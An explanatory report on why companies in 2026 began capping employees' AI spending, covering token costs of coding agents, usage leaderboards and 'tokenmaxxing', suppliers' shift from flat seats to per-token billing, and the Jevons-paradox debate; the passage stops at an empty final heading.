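# Why companies cap their employees' AI use, and how the caps work

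## How companies went from encouraging AI use to capping it

In 2026 many large companies began to limit how much their employees could spend on artificial intelligence because bills had exceeded budgets. Often they had urged employees to use AI as much as possible only months earlier. Much of the money goes to outside developers for chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and for coding tools such as Cursor or Anthropic's Claude Code, which can take over whole programming tasks. The usual remedy is a cap, which limits AI use for a person, team or tool over a set period. Uber and the software firm Samsara have confirmed their caps on the record, while reports of caps at Meta, Tesla, Apple and several other companies rely on leaked memos or unnamed employees.

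### What an employer pays for

A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word. AI models read and write in tokens, and their developers increasingly bill for them. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) cites OpenAI's estimates that a token is about four characters long and that a question of one or two sentences takes about 30 tokens. A model's context is everything it has to read before it produces its next output. For a plain chat question, the context is little more than the question, so even with an answer of a few paragraphs, the exchange comes to several hundred tokens.

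An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps and calls a model again at each one. Its context grows as it works, because each step needs a record of the steps before it. In Computer Weekly's *Pegasystems’ Don Schuerman*, Schuerman, technology chief of the software company Pegasystems (Pega), gives an example in which the first step uses 500 tokens, the second 1,000 and the third 1,500. If that pattern holds for 100 steps, the task uses about 2.5 million tokens. Pega sells an alternative to such agents, and real tasks vary enormously, but the scale is plausible, since The Next Web's *Atlassian puts its engineers on an AI budget* reports that coding agents now use tokens "by the million" on a task. At $5 per million tokens, a price Munis gives for one of Anthropic's leading models, the 100-step task would cost about $12.60 and the chat question a fraction of a cent.

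The bill also depends on which model employees use. Frontier models are the most capable on sale at a given time, and usually the most expensive. Other models cost less per token because they are smaller, older or open-weight (available for anyone to download and run). An employer can therefore lower its bill by reducing the number of tokens used or the price of each.

### Leaderboards and performance reviews

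Before companies capped AI use, they worried that staff wouldn't use the tools. Many software developers distrusted AI's output and resisted using it regularly. *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* (Conaway, 2026), written for the software research programme DORA, describes internal leaderboards of AI use as partly a response to that reluctance. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, traces the leaderboards to Shopify, which built one in 2025 and later renamed it a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. Microsoft has had one since January 2026, and vice-presidents who spend most of the day in meetings have been among the company's 20 heaviest users. Uber ranked whole teams (Fortune, 2026). An engineer told Gergely that a desktop widget at Salesforce showed each person the minimum they should be spending on AI.

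Companies also began to consider AI use when judging employees. Meta's head of personnel told employees in 2025 that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation for 2026. Staff at the consulting firm Accenture who did not use AI risked missing out on promotion, according to Tom's Hardware. Executives publicly encouraged heavy use. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, which profits from heavy AI use, said in March that it would be deeply alarming if an engineer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, said that an engineer who spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens was five to ten times more productive and should keep doing it with "no limit."

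The practice became known as tokenmaxxing, which means using as many tokens as possible or rewarding staff for doing so. The best-known example was Claudeonomics, a dashboard that a Meta employee built independently and named after Anthropic's model Claude. It drew on usage data for more than 85,000 colleagues, listed the top 250 and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". The news site The Information revealed it in early April 2026. In 30 days, Meta's employees had used over 60 trillion tokens, and the top-ranked person had used about 280 billion. That averages more than 100,000 tokens a second, which is only possible with many agents running at once.

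The cost to Meta is much less certain. Munis estimates that the top user's tokens cost more than $1.4 million, at $5 per million tokens. Gergely estimates that the whole company's tokens for the month would have cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, but thinks discounts could have brought that down towards $100 million. At Munis's price, the same 60 trillion tokens would have cost $300 million, a third of Gergely's figure before discounts. All of these figures are outsiders' estimates.

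Claudeonomics closed two days after the story came out. According to the notice that replaced it, the reason was that its data had been shared outside the company. Meta told Fortune that the employee had taken it down without being asked to by the company. Gergely suspects that the waste had become embarrassing. Engineers at Meta had described colleagues running agents that used huge numbers of tokens for little or no result. Bosworth, the technology chief, also changed his tone, writing in an April memo that "Token usage alone is not a measure of impact of any kind" (quoted in Human Resources Director's *AI tokens are exposing what companies got wrong about adoption*).

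People inflated their AI usage numbers for understandable reasons. One fairly new Microsoft engineer, worried about job security, told Gergely that they asked the AI questions the documentation already answered, had it prototype features nobody intended to build, and gave it work they could have done faster by hand. At Salesforce, developers looked up their colleagues' spending and aimed slightly above the average. These few anonymous accounts show how employees gamed the numbers, but not how much of total AI use came from gaming.

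Amazon's case is better documented. In May, employees said colleagues were using an in-house agent tool for unnecessary work to raise their token counts, according to Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026). Amazon also had a leaderboard, KiroRank, which scored staff on their activity on Kiro, the company's coding platform. Some employees admitted to 404 Media they had cheated to climb it, one of them after managers complained of too little AI use. KiroRank closed on 29 May.

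Amazon has given several explanations for closing the leaderboard. It officially announced that the leaderboard had achieved its purpose of getting people to use AI. The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks* reports that senior vice-president Dave Treadwell told staff it had created extra costs, and asked them not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". Amazon told Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘We may be flying blind’*, that KiroRank was a beta version that only some employees had used. A beta version with limited use seems unlikely to have achieved that purpose across Amazon's workforce, and the employees who spoke to 404 Media suspected that the real reasons were cheating and cost.

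### From the first caps to the autumn cuts

Salesforce already had monthly spending limits for Claude Code and Cursor, but employees could exceed them by pressing a button, and in April the limits were removed for some engineering departments to avoid slowing anyone down. Uber introduced limits that spring, after using up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months. Each employee can spend up to $1,500 per month on each tool. *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (Willison, 2026) quotes a Bloomberg report in which a spokesperson confirmed this. As of early June, the limits had been introduced over "recent months".

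The shift became widely visible in June, when the Financial Times, in *‘We created a monster’*, named Amazon, Walmart, Cisco, Uber and Meta as early adopters that had capped use, discouraged waste or steered staff to cheaper models. The measures varied. Walmart had capped tokens on its own internal agent, while for Cisco the newspaper quoted only an executive weighing demand for agents against their cost. Meta told staff in a June memo that internal AI use was on course to cost billions of dollars in 2026 and that it would introduce caps and track spending in real time, according to Shopifreaks (2026), summarising The Information. The Information also reported, citing one person at AT&T, that the company had begun restricting some employees' access to the coding assistant GitHub Copilot.

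More companies limited AI use in July. Tesla capped each employee's AI spending at $200 a week from 6 July, according to an internal memo cited in Kay's *Tesla Caps Employee AI Spend at $200 per Week After Adoption Push*. Adobe was ending unlimited access to Claude, according to leaked material in 404 Media's *Companies Are Throttling Employees’ AI Use Because It’s Too Expensive*. The article also reported that spending in at least one case had tripled to more than $15 million a month. The software company Atlassian gave employees "wallets" with monthly caps of up to $2,000, according to The Guardian's *Atlassian tightens tracking of staff AI use* (2026).

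Accounts differ on how typical the famous cases are. Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026), in *TokenBudgeting*, spoke to more than 50 corporate customers for the research firm SemiAnalysis and found that most had a hard cap, one that stops further use. They consider the stories about Meta and Uber overstated, and attribute what happened there to incentives and loose oversight that they did not find elsewhere. SemiAnalysis sells forecasts of AI companies' revenue and recruited some of its contacts at an industry conference, so this evidence is hardly neutral. It is still useful because it shows that a company can set a budget without ever having had a tokenmaxxing problem.

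In September, Meta told employees that performance reviews would no longer depend on how much they used AI. Shopifreaks' *Meta stops grading employees on how much AI they use* (2026) reports that about two dozen employees had sued in July, arguing that Meta's layoffs in May penalised people on medical or parental leave, who had no way to run up AI usage, and that Meta denies this. Microsoft, among the last of the big companies to act, has since limited what its engineers can spend on AI, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’*.

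In the autumn, several journalists, including Hale (2026) in *Accenture employees will only be able to spend $29 on Claude*, reported that Accenture had set a monthly limit of $29 per person. The leaked memo behind the story, as Waterschoot (2026) describes it in *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment*, is less drastic: Accenture pays $29 per person per month centrally, and anything above that needs authorisation and comes out of a project's budget. Accenture told Forbes that reports of a "firm limit" were incorrect. The memo supports the company on that point, although one employee reportedly lost access altogether.

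In October, Apple lowered the daily AI spending limit for some engineers from $300 to $200, according to Bloomberg's *Apple Cuts Employee Budgets For AI Usage in Move to Reduce Spending* (2026), which drew on people with knowledge of the change. Apple plans to lower the limit to $100 for some engineers and to as little as $25 for some teams, according to Tilo's *Apple lowers employees' AI spending cap* (2026), which cites the same report. Even at $200 a day, an engineer could spend about $4,000 in a month of 20 working days, well over twice what Uber allows for any single tool.

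### What Fortune found in August

Fortune published a much-cited account of the change on 12 August 2026, in a weekly newsletter for chief information officers. Kell (2026), in *CIOs and CTOs spent years lauding AI*, reported that some technology chiefs who had promoted AI for years were restricting how often staff could use it and retraining them to use smaller, cheaper models. The article draws on technology chiefs at five companies and a forecaster at the research firm Gartner. It is not a survey and does not show how many companies have taken either step.

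Only one of the five, Stephen Franchetti of Samsara, describes caps, which apply to some non-technical employees, while groups such as research and development have more leeway. The property brokerage Compass sets a budget for every engineer "so they are aware of how they're spending", which sounds more like a reminder than a limit. The retraining comes mainly from Yum Brands, the owner of KFC and Taco Bell, whose technology chief thinks basic models could handle perhaps 95% of tasks and says token spending there is not yet "a material number". The health insurer Cigna has approved more than 70 models so that staff can use cheaper ones for simpler work. Docusign, which makes electronic-signature software, reduced how much context its coding agents read.

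The evidence for caps in Kell's article comes from one company, or two on a generous reading. Kell also writes that some companies have overshot their 2026 AI budgets without a matching return, but does not name them. Unlike most of the June and July reporting, the article quotes executives by name, and they come from insurance, restaurants and property as well as software. This is good evidence that concern about AI bills had spread beyond the largest technology companies, but it does not show much about how common caps had become.

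Some companies had little to reverse. Compass's technology chief told Kell that the company was cautious about token spending from early on and never required engineers to write all their code with AI. "We never had leaderboards," Aaron Levie, chief executive of the online storage company Box, told The Information. Pega's founder, Alan Trefler, took a similar position, calling tokenmaxxing "ridiculous" in the announcement of a product that charges customers per completed task. His remark is a sales pitch about customers' habits, so it is weaker evidence than Levie's statement about Box's own staff. At the data company Databricks, the AI budget for engineers was still unlimited in mid-June, according to an engineering leader quoted in The Next Web's *The tokenmaxxing era is over. Now companies are ‘tokenminimizing’*.

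## Why bills rose while the price of a token fell

A company's AI bill is the product of four numbers:

users × tasks per user × tokens per task × price per token

A falling price lowers the bill only if the other three terms, multiplied together, grow more slowly than the price falls. At many companies they grew much faster. Tokens per task probably grew the most, because employees moved from chat assistants to agents. Any given level of ability became far cheaper, but employers kept buying newer models, and the average price they paid per token seems to have risen in early 2026, while Uber was using up its annual budget.

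### Why agents use so many tokens

After each step, an agent adds the result, such as the contents of a file it opened, to its context and sends the whole context to the model again. *FlowPlan* (2026), a paper on making coding agents cheaper, explains that token use therefore grows with both the number of calls and the amount of context repeated in each one.

Suppose the context holds C tokens at the start and each step adds d more. The first step reads C tokens, the second C + d and the third C + 2d. Over n steps the model reads this many tokens in total:

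nC + d·n(n − 1)/2

The first part grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the second grows roughly with the square of that number. In Schuerman's example of a 100-step task, C and d are both 500. C is usually much larger for a coding agent, because it includes the agent's standing instructions and descriptions of its tools. Much of d is text from files. In a test for *SWE-Pruner* (2026), a coding agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 used 76.1% of its tokens on reading operations, and what it read stayed in the context for later steps.

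If a task starts with 20,000 tokens of context (C) and each step adds 2,000 (d), the model reads 200,000 + 90,000 = 290,000 tokens over ten steps. Over fifty steps it reads 1,000,000 + 2,450,000 = 3.45 million, about twelve times as many tokens for five times as many steps. In August 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 cost roughly $10 per million tokens, twice as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Cracks in the AI Thesis* by Ramp, which manages corporate spending and publishes data on what its customers pay for AI. At $10 per million, the ten-step task costs about $2.90 and the fifty-step task about $34.50.

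Output costs more per token than input, but it adds little to the bill in this example. The investor Tunguz, in *There's not enough AI*, puts Fable 5's output price at $50 per million tokens. Even if the model wrote all 2,000 tokens that each step adds, fifty steps would produce 100,000 output tokens, which cost $5. Many models also generate reasoning tokens, a kind of internal deliberation before the answer. Customers pay for these too, often without seeing them, and another 2,000 per step would add $5 at the output price.

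Businesses pay less than list prices imply. Ramp found that they paid about $1.00 per million tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 in April 2026, while Tunguz gives its list prices as $5 for input and $25 for output. An average so far below even the input price suggests that most of the tokens were discounted, probably through prompt caching, which lowers the price of rereading the same text but not the number of tokens the model processes. With a similar discount, the fifty-step task on Fable 5 would cost about $7.

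Usage records fit the formula. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) analysed coding-agent logs from the software company JetBrains. About 400 engineers made 3.1 million calls in six weeks, or about 250 per engineer per working day. In the median call, the model received about 400 times as many tokens as it produced.

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), Bai, Huang and colleagues ran eight models as agents on 500 real software problems, four times each. On average, the agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code and 3,500 times as many as a single reasoning question. Input tokens accounted for most of the cost, even with caching. The models date from 2025, so the exact ratios are probably out of date, but newer agents still resend their context.

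### Retries and parallel agents

Employers pay for failed attempts as well as successful ones, and failures often cost more. Bai and colleagues found that models generally used more tokens on the problems none of them could solve than on those they all solved, probably because models are bad at recognising a hopeless task and so keep exploring and rereading files. When the same problem was run repeatedly, models viewed and edited the same files repeatedly more often in the expensive runs, and accuracy stopped improving beyond a moderate cost.

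The formula also shows why an agent reads fewer tokens if it starts over after failing than if it continues in the same conversation. If it fails after fifty steps and begins again with a clean context for another fifty, the two attempts read 6.9 million tokens. If it takes those fifty extra steps in the same conversation, it reads 11.9 million, unless the software shortens the history along the way.

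Token use is hard to budget for. Of four runs at the same problem, the most expensive typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Human judgement of difficulty was a poor guide to token use. Of the tasks that experts thought would take a programmer less than 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task in the hardest group, those expected to take over an hour. The models' forecasts of their own use correlated only weakly to moderately with the real figures (0.39 at best) and were systematically too low.

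Some systems run several agents at once, and an agent can start others. Jack Gold, an industry analyst, told investors that these extra agents can generate "tens to hundreds of thousands more tokens per transaction", according to Fierce Network's *AI enters cost crunch era as hyperscalers zero in on affordability, controls*. Still, dividing work among agents can use fewer tokens than giving it all to one. With the numbers above, five agents taking ten steps each would read 1.45 million tokens, less than half of what one agent reads in fifty steps. The waste comes from duplication. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) describes earlier research on a "communication tax", the duplicate tokens that agents with different roles pass to one another. In one such system, ChatDev, the code-review phase used 59.4% of the tokens.

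### How much each term grew

Comparisons between agents and chat don't show how quickly companies' use grew, since nobody replaced every chat with an agent. Estimates from workplaces are much smaller than Bai's ratios. Redress Compliance, a consultancy, examined 60 to 90 corporate AI workloads between 2024 and 2026. Input per query had grown to two to four times its 2024 level as companies added instructions and background material. Moving a workload from single prompts to agents multiplied the tokens per task by three to ten. Will Sommer of Gartner estimates that complex uses such as agents take three to five times as many tokens per query, according to CIO Dive. Both firms sell advice on technology spending, but their figures are plausible and roughly agree.

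Redress also found that the buyers most surprised by their bills had mistakenly budgeted by multiplying the price per token by the previous year's consumption.

The number of users grew as well. In July 2026, 56% of the American businesses in Ramp's data paid for AI, up about five percentage points, according to TechInformed. Growth within companies could be much faster. Uber's technology chief wrote in August that the company had quadrupled the number of employees using frontier tools while its cost per token fell (Rogelberg, 2026, *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*). He did not say whether Uber's total use had gone up or down.

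The number of users doesn't predict the bill well, because a few people account for so much of it. At JetBrains, an engineer at the 90th percentile used 71 times as many tokens over five weeks as one at the 10th. The consultancy Bain estimates that the top 5% of users in each company often consume more than everyone else combined. Quadrupling the number of users could therefore add little to the bill if the new users use AI lightly.

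The number of tasks per user is the hardest term to measure. Bain's analysts think that once teams discover what agents can do, they soon find "10 more workflows" for them. In a survey at JetBrains, technical staff reported on the agents they had used that week, and 89% of these reports included a use other than writing code, such as research or planning. The survey shows a wide range of uses at one company, but not whether tasks per user grew. The Next Web's *Token prices fell 98%. Enterprise AI bills tripled* reports that agentic tools raised token consumption per developer 18.6-fold, a figure that combines growth in tasks with growth in tokens per task.

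### Which price fell

The best-known statistics come from Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. In *Cheaper Tokens, Bigger Bills* (Slok, June 2026), he wrote that the price of a token had fallen more than 90% since 2023. Over a shorter period, since late 2025, he wrote, an index from the data company Silicon Data had roughly doubled. He described the index as tracking total spending on language models. Fortune repeated the claim in June and August.

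The second half of the claim is almost certainly a misreading. The index is called the LLM Token Expenditure Index, but a footnote to Slok's chart describes it as a price per million tokens. In *LLM Token Expenditure Index*, Salas explains that it is an average over more than 400 models, weighted by customer spending on each. The trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) likewise describes it as a measure of "the price and mix" of token use. It does not measure total spending or the total number of tokens. If the index doubles, the average token costs about twice as much, which can happen without any change in list prices. For example, a company that sends 10% of its tokens to a model priced at $5 per million and the rest to one priced at $1 pays an average of $1.40 per million. If it raises the expensive model's share to 45%, it pays $2.80.

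The index suggests that customers moved to more expensive models as budgets were running out. It later fell from a peak of about $2.07 in May to $0.97 at the end of August, according to Enterprise DNA's *LLM token prices have fallen almost 60% since May*. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports a similar pattern in what American businesses paid, with a peak of $1.15 in March and $0.68 in early September. Ramp attributes the fall to suppliers' price cuts and growing use of cheaper models. The two series differ in level and timing, as expected given their different customers and methods, but neither shows the price companies paid falling steadily while their bills rose.

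Bain found that the cost of tokens halved in the year to December 2025, while consumption "grew by 4.5 times". If that means 4.5 times as many tokens, spending rose to 2.25 times its earlier level. Fortune's article, Rogelberg (2026), *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*, gives the growth as 450%, which would put spending at 2.75 times its earlier level. Bain doesn't explain whose tokens it counted, so these numbers are best taken as a rough indication that consumption rose by more than enough to offset the fall in price.

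The price of a fixed level of ability fell sharply. A model as capable as GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024, according to Stanford figures in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that models in the class of GPT-4, its more capable successor, became about 1,000 times cheaper in two years. They used price and usage data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to hundreds of models.

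Frontier list prices followed a very different pattern. Demirer and colleagues found that prices across the market fell sharply between mid-2023 and early 2024, then stayed fairly stable. Developers of closed models (those that only the developer and its partners can run) mostly kept a model's launch price for its whole life and often charged about the same for its successor. The average price that OpenRouter's customers paid barely changed in 2025 because they kept moving to better models. This is hard to reconcile with the halving that Bain reported for the same year, although Bain may have measured different customers or a different kind of price.

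In 2026 some frontier prices rose. Fable 5's output price was double that of Anthropic's Opus 5, according to Tunguz, and the output price of Google's flagship rose from $1.50 to $12 per million tokens over four generations. The consultancy Everest Group, by contrast, charts a sharp decline in the input prices of OpenAI's and Anthropic's flagships. Both can be true if most of that decline came in the early years. Buyers who always used the best model have probably seen little or no price reduction since early 2024, while those satisfied with 2023's abilities could have cut the price to almost nothing.

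Few employers wanted models that were only as capable as those of 2023. Bain's analysts write that when a new model comes out, nobody says, "Great, I'll keep using the old model and pocket the savings." At JetBrains, a new frontier model accounted for 45% of all token use within two weeks of its arrival. But Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens that Ramp's customers bought from Anthropic in the model's first month or so, and Ramp concluded that for most customers its extra ability was not worth the price.

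### The Jevons paradox

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal after James Watt's steam engine made coal use more efficient. Cheaper steam power had created so many new uses that they consumed more coal than the engine saved. Slok calls rising AI bills "Jevons paradox in action", and much of the press has adopted this explanation.

The paradox applies only if the falling price causes the bill to grow. Economists measure how use responds to price with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. A price cut raises total spending if the elasticity is above 1 and lowers it if the elasticity is below 1.

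Demirer and colleagues estimated the price elasticity of demand from daily differences in what competing suppliers charged for the same open-weight model, which holds the model's quality constant. Their preferred estimate is 1.11, slightly above the 1 needed for a Jevons effect. But the elasticity for the whole market must be substantially smaller, because when one supplier cuts its price, some of its new customers come from other suppliers of the same model. OpenRouter also sends some requests to cheaper suppliers automatically, which inflates the apparent response. The researchers therefore take the result as evidence against a short-run effect, though they leave open a larger one over several years, as companies decide how far to adopt AI. The data cover mainly start-ups and app developers, and large employers may behave differently.

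*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports a higher figure, 1.42, from a simulation in which the price of AI suddenly halves. The result shows that a Jevons effect is possible under the paper's assumptions, but it does not measure what customers did.

Bain's numbers allow a rough check. With an elasticity of 1.11, halving the price would slightly more than double the number of tokens. Bain reports at least 4.5 times as many, so another doubling would have to come from something other than price. Since the true market-wide elasticity is probably lower, price may well explain less than half of the growth. This calculation is only a guide because it applies a short-run estimate from one marketplace to a full year of growth elsewhere.

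An alternative explanation is that agents became good enough to be worth running. At the 2022 price of $20 per million tokens, the fifty-step task above would have cost $69, which some employers would have paid for a working piece of software. The larger obstacle was that GPT-3.5 would very probably have failed at the task. But prices fell as agents improved, and nobody has cleanly separated the two effects.

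The other alternative explanation is that employers rewarded heavy use. An employee who ran pointless agents to climb a leaderboard at Meta or Amazon was not responding to the price of a token, because the company paid. The same is true of anyone with an unlimited account. AI was free to these employees before and after any price cut, so cheaper tokens could affect their use only through the employer, for instance if it bought more licences. There is no good estimate of how many tokens employees used because of these incentives, but their existence makes the Jevons explanation incomplete. This is also the easiest part of the growth for a company to reverse.

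Token prices fell quickly in the summer of 2026. Volume rose, but Ramp thought it might not have risen enough to make up for the lower prices, and spending per employee at the most AI-intensive firms fell by nearly 10% in August. That drop is the opposite of the Jevons effect, but it is weak evidence either way because caps were spreading at the same time and many engineers take holidays in August.

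### Forecasts

Forecasters mostly expect bills to keep growing, although they usually predict spending rather than token use. Gartner expects spending on AI models and platforms to rise 63% in 2026, to $64 billion. Its analyst Sommer argues that leading models are becoming "more token-hungry faster than they are getting cheaper". Firms surveyed by the Atlanta Fed (2026) expected to spend $2,068 per employee on AI in 2026, up from $1,358 in 2025. The survey covers all kinds of AI investment, which helps explain why the Atlanta Fed's estimate for all private American firms, about $280 billion, is much larger than Gartner's.

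Gartner predicts that AI coding will cost more than the average developer's salary by 2028, according to a Reuters article carried by Inside Retail. Bain puts spending on tokens in software engineering at only 1% to 2% of the cost of staff. Starting from 2%, spending would have to grow about sevenfold in each of two years to match the cost of staff. If it grew at the rate Bain's figures imply for 2025, it would reach only 10% to 15% of that cost in the same two years. Bain's analysts also describe a scenario, which they say is not a forecast, in which tokens make up 30% of the combined cost of staff and tokens.

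A few companies are much closer to Gartner's prediction. The typical firm in the top 1% of Ramp's data spent $7,205 per employee in August, or about $86,000 a year, which is comparable to a salary. The median firm spent about $12 per employee in July. Gartner's forecast could come true for the heaviest users by 2028 and still be far off for the average company.

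## The move from flat subscriptions to paying per token

An employer that pays a fixed fee per user can use many times more tokens without its bill changing. Anthropic and OpenAI sold much of their service to businesses this way until late 2025. Over the following months, they and GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary behind Copilot, moved many business customers to per-token billing. Some customers' bills rose several-fold even though their staff were working much as before.

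### What a flat fee hides

Under a flat fee, a company buys a "seat" for each user and pays the same for someone who asks two questions a month as for someone who runs agents all day. Anthropic's old enterprise plan had $200 Premium seats and $40 Standard seats, according to *Anthropic's Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers* by Forrester, a research firm that advises technology buyers. Anthropic promised in August 2025 that a seat included "enough usage for a typical workday" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*).

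Under a flat subscription, the supplier bears the cost of heavy use and recovers it from the fees of people who rarely use the product. Usage limits protect the supplier from the most extreme cases. The employer's invoice shows only the number of seats, so the finance department can't see who uses AI heavily and has little reason to ask. Forrester argues that flat pricing works only while most users consume a small fraction of what their fee allows, and that agents and automated scripts have made this no longer true. GitHub (2026) gave much the same reason for changing its prices, saying that a quick chat question and an agent session of several hours could cost the customer the same.

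With per-token billing, the supplier charges a separate price per token for new input, cached input (text the model has already processed) and output. The employer then pays very little for light users and bears the cost of heavy ones.

### The new terms

The main business plans now work as follows. Prices are for annual contracts where the supplier offers a choice.

| Plan | Monthly fee per user | Use included | When it runs out |
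|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot Business | $19 | $19 of credits, shared across the company | The company chooses to pay for more or to stop |
| GitHub Copilot Enterprise | $39 | $39 of credits, shared across the company | The company chooses to pay for more or to stop |
| Anthropic Enterprise, bought online | $20 | None; the company buys credits in advance | Use stops for everyone until the company buys more |
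| Anthropic Enterprise, bought through sales staff | $20 | None; Anthropic sends a monthly invoice | Nothing runs out, and use stops only at a limit the company has set |
| ChatGPT Business, standard seat | $20 | An allowance for each user | Advanced features stop unless the company has bought credits |
| ChatGPT Enterprise, credit-based contract | Depends on the contract | Credits shared across the company | Use continues at extra cost unless the company has set a limit |

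GitHub switched from counting "premium requests" to charging by the token on 1 June 2026. Users who run out can no longer continue with a cheaper model, as they could before, but code completions, the short suggestions that appear as a programmer types, are still free of charge. The included credits go into a credit pool shared by all of a company's employees. A company with 100 Business seats gets $1,900 of credits a month, and light users' unused credits cover heavy users until the pool is empty. For the first three months, existing customers received larger monthly credits of $30 per Business user and $70 per Enterprise user. When that offer ended in September, their included credits fell by 37% and 44% respectively, while the fee stayed the same.

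Anthropic's change is harder to date. Forrester places it in May 2026, but an Anthropic spokesperson told The Information that it took effect in November 2025, and Gizmodo corrected an article that had called it new in April. Existing customers moved when their annual contracts came up for renewal, so many noticed only in the spring. At first Anthropic charged a monthly seat fee of $20 for technical users and $10 for others. It has since merged the two, and according to Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?*, the seat fee now covers only access. Customers pay for every token at API rates, the list prices developers pay when their own software calls a model. Forrester reports that Anthropic no longer offers discounts on those rates, which were typically 10% to 15%.

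If a company buys Anthropic's plan online, one heavy user can empty the balance and lock out everyone else, whereas heavy use on a plan bought through the sales team only increases the invoice. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic shifts enterprise billing to token-based pricing*, reported in April that customers also had to commit to a monthly spend based on Anthropic's own estimate of their use.

OpenAI moved Codex, its coding agent, from per-message to per-token pricing on 2 April and extended this to existing Enterprise customers with credit-based contracts on 23 April. It also introduced Codex-only seats with no fixed fee (*Codex now offers pay-as-you-go pricing for teams*, 2026) and cut the ordinary Business seat from $25 to $20. For Enterprise customers on credits, the cap on extra spending is set to "No limit" by default (*Flexible pricing for the Enterprise, Edu, and Business plans*), so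 the company pays for whatever staff use unless an administrator changes the setting. Other Enterprise contracts charge in dollars instead of credits. OpenAI lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million tokens of new input, $0.40 for cached input and $40 for output.

Smaller customers can still pay flat fees. OpenAI stopped selling new Codex-only seats to Business customers on 24 June. In August, *Premium seats are coming to ChatGPT Business* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a Premium seat with five times the usage of a standard one. That seat costs $100 a month on an annual plan. Anthropic still sells groups of up to 150 people a Team plan whose fee includes some use.

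### One team under both schemes

Suppose a team of ten programmers is using Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in the spring of 2026. Nine of them give an agent one task per working day, and the tenth runs many agents at once and completes 40 a day. Each task takes fifty steps, as in the earlier example, and reads 3.45 million tokens in total. The team averages 245 model calls per person per day, close to the 250 at JetBrains.

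If caching works perfectly, only 118,000 of those tokens are new, and the other 3.33 million cost a tenth of the normal input price. If the model writes 500 tokens at each step, and leaving aside any charge for storing text in the cache, one task costs this much at Opus 4.6's list prices:

0.118 × $5 + 3.332 × $0.50 + 0.025 × $25 = $2.88

Over a month of 20 working days, the team would pay about this much:

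| | Flat fee of $200 | $20 seat plus tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Nine light users | $1,800 | $700 |
| One heavy user | $200 | $2,320 |
| Whole team | $2,000 | $3,020 |

The bill rises by half, and one person accounts for more than three-quarters of the new total. If all ten people had been light users, the new bill would have been about $780, less than before. The increase also depends on how well the company had matched seats to people. If the nine light users had been on $40 Standard seats, and those seats had covered their needs, the old bill would have been $560 and the new one more than five times as high.

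### Sudden increases

Staff at Workato, a software company with 1,300 employees, started using agents in the summer of 2025, and Anthropic moved the company to per-token billing the following May. "Our spend went up 7x the first day," its chief information officer, Carter Busse, told the Financial Times. Employees are unlikely to have used seven times as much AI overnight, so most of the increase probably came from use that the flat fee had covered. Busse gave no dollar amounts, and the first day may not be typical of the months that followed.

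Pylon, which makes AI software, faced a much higher bill because it was hiring. Chandonnet (2026), in *AI token costs are forcing companies to rethink how they hire*, reports that the company was approaching 150 users on its Anthropic plan in June, and that its bill would more than triple when it reached that number. Chief executive Marty Kausas had to choose between reducing use and accepting a bill of $1.4 million. The threshold matches the maximum size that Runbear, a software vendor, gives for Anthropic's Team plan. When a company at that maximum hires another person, the amount it pays for its existing employees changes too.

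Chandonnet doesn't say what period the $1.4 million covers. Over a year, it comes to about $780 per user per month. As a monthly bill, it would be more than $9,300 per user, above the typical firm in Ramp's top 1%, so a year is much more likely. The figure also appears to be a projection, since Kausas responded by setting ceilings for some non-technical employees. An anonymous Reddit user described a similar jump in March, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic's Enterprise Jump to API Pricing Hits Teams at 150 Users*. The company in the post passed 150 users, had to upgrade, and spent "hundreds of dollars" within hours, after the working day had ended.

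Similar surprises had followed Cursor's pricing change in 2025. Customers who were used to losing access after 500 requests ran up large bills instead, and Cursor offered refunds for unexpected use during a period of nearly three weeks.

The most dramatic story, which many outlets reported in May 2026, is that a company spent $500 million on Claude in one month because it had not set limits. It is also the least reliable, because it comes from one sentence in Axios' *AI sticker shock hits corporate America* (2026), which attributes the claim to an unnamed AI consultant talking about an unnamed client. Axios doesn't give the client's industry or headcount, or cite any document. Later coverage, such as Tom's Hardware's *Mystery company accidentally blew $500 million on Claude AI*, relies on Axios and so adds no confirmation.

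The amount is possible but very large. Willison cites a rumour that Anthropic would take in $10.9 billion in the second quarter, or about $3.6 billion a month. If so, this one client would have supplied about a seventh of a month's revenue. Even if the client spent as much per employee as the typical firm in Ramp's top 1% did in August, it would need about 69,000 employees to reach that amount. Very few companies are that large and use AI that heavily. The report might be true, but it is an anecdote and poor evidence of typical AI bills.

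### Why annual budgets failed

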